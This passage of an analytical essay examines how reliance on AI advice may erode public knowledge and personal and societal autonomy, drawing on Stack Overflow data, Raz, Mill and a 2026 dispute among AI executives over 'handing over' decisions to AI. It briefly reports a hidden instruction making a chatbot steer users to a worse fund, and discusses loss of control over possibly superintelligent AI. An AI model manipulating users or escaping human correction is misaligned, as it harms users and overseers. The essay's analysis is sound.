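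They suggest measuring elasticity by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and tracking how much their members contribute to public knowledge. However, they define elasticity as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, whereas the original model uses the response of effort to the return on effort. Their measure is therefore not directly comparable with the threshold of 4.

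People may also put the effort they save into harder problems, which could add more to shared knowledge than the easy ones did. And AI may make knowledge easier to share, for example by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication. The original paper examines a version of the model in which better AI also improves sharing. In that version, shared knowledge still dwindles as AI advice becomes more accurate, unless sharing improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

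Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model's fixed categories exclude new skills, such as judging AI output, and point to earlier false alarms about writing and printing. They consider a cap on accuracy politically unrealistic because no company wants to make its product worse and countries that lead in AI have little reason to agree to a limit. Rules for particular professions would be easier to introduce.

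Robbins criticises the model in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* for treating people as identical generations that never overlap. Denise's old manager, for instance, knows the industry and could pass that knowledge on to younger workers however good chatbots become. Such people would at least slow a collapse. Whether they could prevent one depends on whether they keep learning as the industry changes.

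The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge is also too strong. Someone who knows no medicine still benefits from correct advice to call an ambulance. If knowledge of one's own case had even a little value by itself, people would always have some reason to learn, and shared knowledge could fall to a low level but not to zero.

### When AI produces new knowledge

The main version of the model assumes that only people produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption. It no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems now solve open problems, or in biology, where AlphaFold has predicted the structures of many proteins.

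The original paper partly answers the objection with a version of the model in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi instead let AI's contribution grow as AI improves, so shared knowledge can increase if AI adds more than is lost when people contribute less.

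Their version fits mathematics better than personal advice, because a computer can check a proof and more capable systems find more proofs. No program can check whether a course will lead to a job or an apology will save a friendship, so someone has to try it and report what happened. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it can replace what people learn from each other about careers and relationships.

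AI companies could learn such things from users who come back and say how a decision turned out. The knowledge would then be kept, but in private records and models instead of on a forum where anyone could read and question it.

### The decline of public question-and-answer sites

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions in public, offers a partial test. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), it received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 969 in September 2026.

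The decline in Stack Overflow questions began before ChatGPT but became much faster afterwards. Questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 8% a year, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). They then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The site's reputation for hostile moderation may explain some of the earlier decline, but it existed before 2023, so it is less likely to explain why the decline sped up.

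Losing many of the missing questions may have mattered little, because the site had already answered similar ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. After ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in topics where the site already had a lot of material.

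If the whole site followed the Python pattern, the number of advanced questions fell by about 70% between 2022 and 2025, even though their share rose. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an early study in which questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month, after ChatGPT's release. The entire site now gets fewer than 1,700 questions a month.

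Experts seem to be leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. But experts can also leave for reasons other than AI. On a sister site about Ethereum, a blockchain platform, experts' share of accepted answers fell mostly before ChatGPT was released. Users with the highest reputations wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026).

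Posting has held up better in communities that give everyday advice. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities on subjects such as law, health and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, compared with the same months a year earlier. The rise was not statistically significant, but the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

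Six months is a short time, and far more people use AI now. The number of posts in the advice communities, relative to the hobby ones, was 24% higher in 2024–25 than in 2021–22, but changes in how Google displays Reddit may have caused much of that. AI-written posts could also have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this and estimated that the share of AI-written posts had risen by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

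Reddit is the more relevant comparison for personal advice. Programmers may have been so quick to stop asking strangers because they can run an AI's code and see whether it works. People with a legal or family problem cannot test an answer this way, and may want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing.

None of these counts shows that people learn less. A programmer who stops posting may still work as hard on her code and discuss it with colleagues or an AI. Stack Overflow's head of community similarly says that people have changed how they get knowledge and that the knowledge has not disappeared (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow*, 2026), though the company has an interest in saying so. Its archive is still there, but it will gradually go out of date without new questions.

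Kallel and El Louadi propose a harder test. If the feedback is real, AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. In programming, AI has so far become much better at writing code instead, even though people have largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow. But AI can learn by running code and checking the result, so programming may be one of the last fields to show the predicted decline.

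### Training AI on behaviour that AI has shaped

Shared knowledge could also suffer if people keep producing plenty of data but AI influences what they produce. Companies train AI models on records of what people write and do. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that as more people follow AI advice, these records will increasingly reflect the advice of earlier models.

Suppose chatbots tell thousands of former claims handlers to retrain in medical billing, and many do. A later model trained on their career histories could treat medical billing as the natural choice for claims handlers and recommend it more strongly. The histories would be real but not independent evidence that the advice was good.

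This differs from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated material lose information, especially about rare cases. A company can reduce that problem by removing AI-written text, keeping older data or paying people to write new text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that none of these measures removes AI's influence on how people now think and choose. Older data are free of that influence, but they become less useful as the world changes.

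Some evidence supports the first half of this loop. Words typical of AI writing have become more common in academic papers and podcasts, and in experiments AI has improved individual pieces of creative work while making them more alike. Researchers have not yet studied what happens when a new model learns from people whose behaviour an older one has changed.

Data on how people's choices turn out would help to break the loop. If the claims handlers who retrained could not find work, their employment records would show it, even though a chatbot had influenced their choice. A model trained only on people's choices would miss this failure, but it could correct its advice if it were also trained on the outcomes.

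The speed of retraining may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI system that pools what people believe. They find that some ways of weighting its training data improve what people learn across a broad range of conditions, but only if the system updates slowly enough. They also find that systems trained on local or specialised data reliably help, and that replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

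## Whether deferring to a good AI adviser reduces autonomy

If Denise's chatbot chose jobs better than she could, she would probably be better off following it, but she might have less of a role in shaping her own life. This problem remains even if the advice is honest and she loses no skill. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a society-wide version of it.

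### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported on a view she described as common inside Anthropic. On this view, humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees thought humans would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

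Mills's sources were anonymous, and her report does not show how many employees hold this view. She also quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

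Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), adds that he thought more freedom for AI in such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases and would save lives. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption.

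The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks fit his denial if "life-critical cases" means tasks such as driving, but they are harder to reconcile with it if the phrase covers decisions about how people should live. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls Axios's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions.

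Amodei's rivals had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the phrase Amodei used about AI governance. The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and all three companies sell systems that take over more and more work.

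Some people in the industry seem to expect AI to take over from humans without wanting it to. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his audience to reject this consensus and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). Someone who defers because she sees no alternative has not decided that the adviser is better than she is, so we can learn little from her deference about whether deferring is wise.

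### Raz on when deferring is justified

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that accepting someone else's decision in place of one's own is normally justified if it helps a person act better on reasons that already apply to her. Someone with a pension, for example, already has reasons to want low charges and a steady income. If an adviser can help her get these better than she could alone, following the advice is a way of doing what she already has reason to do.

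Raz also held that an authority's decision should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than be one more thing to weigh. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about pensions correctly, she answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI will be right in about four-fifths of those disagreements. If she always overrules it, she will score 70% instead of the 90% she would get by deferring. Overruling it helps only if she can identify cases where she is more likely to be right, such as those that depend on something she hasn't told it.

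This is a good argument for letting a safer car decide when to brake. It is harder to use where nobody can check the AI's record, because she needs some reason to believe the 90%. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) raises this problem about giving an AI control of the world. It discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned (that it had the right goals). Teslo doubts that people could ever establish this.

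Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Marriage is an obvious candidate. Denise might have been happier with a husband chosen by an algorithm, but much of what a marriage means to people comes from having chosen each other. In such matters, the adviser's greater accuracy is not enough reason for her to defer to it.

Amodei relies on a similar exception when he says that people will sometimes want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. He also compares AI governance to autocracy, arguing that a ruler's greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. So the dispute is mostly about which decisions belong in the exception, and Raz's theory does not list them. A single decision can also belong only partly in the exception. Denise could let a chatbot work out which of her two job offers pays more after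 travel costs, and still decide for herself how much money an extra hour at home is worth.

### Mill on using one's faculties

John Stuart Mill gave a reason to keep choosing even when someone else would choose better. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people exercise judgement, perception and even moral preference only when they make a choice. "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used," he wrote. He thought a person who lets the world choose her plan of life needs no ability except ape-like imitation.

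Part of Mill's argument is a psychological claim close to the personal loop. The experiments on skill give it mixed support. People learn less when AI does their work, but the evidence that they lose abilities they already had is weak. If Denise gets plenty of practice making judgements elsewhere, this claim gives her little reason to choose her own pension fund.

Mill also thought that a life is worth more when the person living it has chosen it, a claim no experiment could refute. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try lawsuits, and said that replacing even the ordinary men and women of his day with them would be a considerable loss. On this view, a person who always followed an adviser's perfect advice would still miss the value of choosing their own life.

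People who are short of time would find it hard to live by this argument. A single parent with two jobs who lets an AI choose her energy supplier, fill in her tax return and plan the week's meals may have more attention left for decisions about her children, which she wants to make herself. Deferring on small matters can therefore help people make their own choices on important ones. Mill also thought that people should learn from others' experience, interpreting it in the light of their own circumstances. A chatbot that explains its reasons makes this easier than one that gives only a verdict.

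### Losing the stars and losing one's values

Sharma and colleagues, who measured the potential for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, argue that people can lose a skill without being disempowered. They give the example of navigating by the stars. A sailor who uses satellites instead still chooses where to go, and usually gets there more safely. If the satellite position is wrong, she has a fair chance of noticing when the coast doesn't match the chart.

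Weighing one's own values is different because it is how a person decides what to aim for. If Denise can no longer decide how much pay she would give up to be home by five, she cannot tell whether a recommended job suits her. She may not find out after taking it either, because she may get used to the job and come to think it was what she wanted.

An AI might still be able to predict what she values. Suppose it could correctly predict, nine times out of ten, which job she would choose after a month's thought. Following its prediction would save her the month and usually lead to the same job. But a month of thinking can change what a person wants. The AI's prediction also depends on a record of choices she made for herself. After twenty years of following predictions, that record would mostly reflect the AI's recommendations, and she might no longer have views of her own for it to predict.

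People have always taken values from parents, religions and spouses, and few work out their values from nothing. Someone who grew up in a strict church can still question its teaching at forty. The danger is therefore losing the ability to reconsider one's values, which a person can keep even if she rarely uses it. Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgements, but a conversation would seldom reveal that someone had lost this ability over several years.

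### When the alternatives have withered

Denise could freely choose to rely on a chatbot today but have little choice about it in ten years. By then her old manager may have retired, the local careers office may have closed, and her friends may pass on whatever their own chatbots tell them. She would still use the chatbot voluntarily, and it might still be her best source of advice.

Raz would not have thought this was enough. He thought autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as mental ability and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and cannot climb out, but has enough food to live on. The man decides when to eat and sleep, and nobody interferes with him, but he has no control over anything that matters.

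Denise would be much better off than the man in the pit, since she could still choose between jobs. People also commonly depend on things that have no real alternative, such as writing, and few think that relying on it makes them less free. But Denise would lose the means to doubt a recommendation and find another opinion worth having. Competing chatbots could offer her such an opinion only if they disagreed when it mattered, and the models in the trading experiments tended to make the same errors.

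Freely agreeing to defer to an AI adviser does not settle whether deferring reduces autonomy. Mill argued that nobody can use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, because she would give up all her later choices. Someone who asks a chatbot is in a very different position, since she can stop tomorrow, but Mill's argument suggests that a free decision to defer justifies less as it becomes harder to reverse. Other people may also be affected without having agreed to anything. If the careers office closes because most people stopped using it, those who never used AI lose it too. Teslo raises the same problem about handing over society, asking where the consent of most of humanity would come in.

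### What a doctor or lawyer has that a chatbot lacks

People defer to doctors and lawyers without thinking it makes them less free. One reason is that professionals can be held accountable for their advice. A client can sue a negligent lawyer, and a regulator can take away the lawyer's licence. A chatbot has no licence, though an injured user may be able to sue the company behind it. But someone who left a good job on a chatbot's advice would struggle to prove what a competent adviser would have said.

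This difference is smaller than it looks, because people have always got most of their advice about careers and marriages from friends, who are not accountable in this way either. AI also has two advantages over professionals. Researchers can ask each model the same thousand questions before its release, which nobody does with every new lawyer, and a company can correct an error for all its users at once.

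That power to change everyone's advice at once is also a concern. A solicitor whose suggestions a family always follows has influence over one family, but if a hundred million people defer to the same model, whoever writes its instructions has influence over all of them. In the University of Bayreuth experiment on investment funds, a hidden instruction made a chatbot steer most people to the worse fund.

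The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person is kind and never uses it. On this view, better advice would not make users free if the company running the AI could still change that advice at will. Users would need some check on the company, such as outside audits of the instructions it gives the AI or an easy way to take their history to a competitor. Patients have similar protection when they can take their medical records to another doctor.

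### When officials ask chatbots

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. A second opinion leaves the decision with him. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, but nobody votes for a minister's human advisers either. It would be more worrying if his civil servants, the opposition and the journalists who question him all consulted the same model. Democracies rely on these people to notice different things, and their disagreements would be less informative if they shared a source.

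Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply inside a government, because much of governing consists of tasks such as drafting regulations, forecasting budgets and deciding who qualifies for a benefit. A government could hand each of these tasks to AI for good reasons and have a minister sign the results. The minister would still have the authority to overrule the AI but might no longer know enough to do so.

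Mills notes that Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. This is a borderline case because distributing resources could count as a task if people set the criteria and could change them, but the AI would be governing if it set the criteria itself.

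### Whether societies could take decisions back

Kulveit and colleagues claim that societies may lose the practical ability to take decisions back from AI, even if they keep the legal right to do so. For example, a parliament may be free to switch off an AI system that assesses benefit claims, but if the caseworkers have left and only AI can apply the rules, payments will stop, which gives the parliament good reason to keep the system on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even without a dramatic event such as an attack by killer robots.

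Competition could also make it hard to take decisions back from AI. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks that organisations tend to give more of themselves to AI over time, whatever their original goals, because those that do succeed. A benefits office faces less of this pressure than a company because it can't lose claimants to competitors. Armies and intelligence agencies may face more.

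AI companies are a test of reversibility. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei wrote that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where to draw the line. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group Apollo Research wants the US government to receive reports on how much of this work companies have automated. Outsiders could then see how much human work remained before all of it was automated, though the reports would not reverse any automation.

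The reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions can keep delegation reversible if they pay for it. The US Naval Academy, for example, stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Losing the skill may not disempower one sailor, but a navy has to plan for every ship losing its satellite signal at once. The academy could restore the course fairly easily because the stars and the mathematics had not changed. A benefits office might find it harder to go back to working without AI, since its old manuals would not cover rules that AI had rewritten over twenty years.

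Keeping even a few experts can let an office rebuild its expertise quickly. Suppose an office with 200 caseworkers automates its work but keeps 20 of them, who decide a random sample of real claims without AI. If every trained caseworker can train one newcomer a year, the office will have 160 after three years and 320 after four. An office that kept nobody would have no one to train newcomers. In the meantime, comparing the 20 caseworkers' decisions with the AI's would help show when the AI was making mistakes.

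Three years is too long to wait after a sudden failure, so the office would also need a simple fallback, such as repeating last month's payments. It would have to switch the AI off from time to time to test the fallback. It is also unclear how much practice experts need to stay competent. The spare caseworkers would look like waste in every year when nothing went wrong, so they would be an easy target for budget cuts.

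These measures assume that people can switch the system off, which may not be possible if it is superintelligent. According to Mowshowitz, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that people could stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, though not on the current path. Mowshowitz himself thinks that every plan he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, either hands control to AI or is at least as bad.
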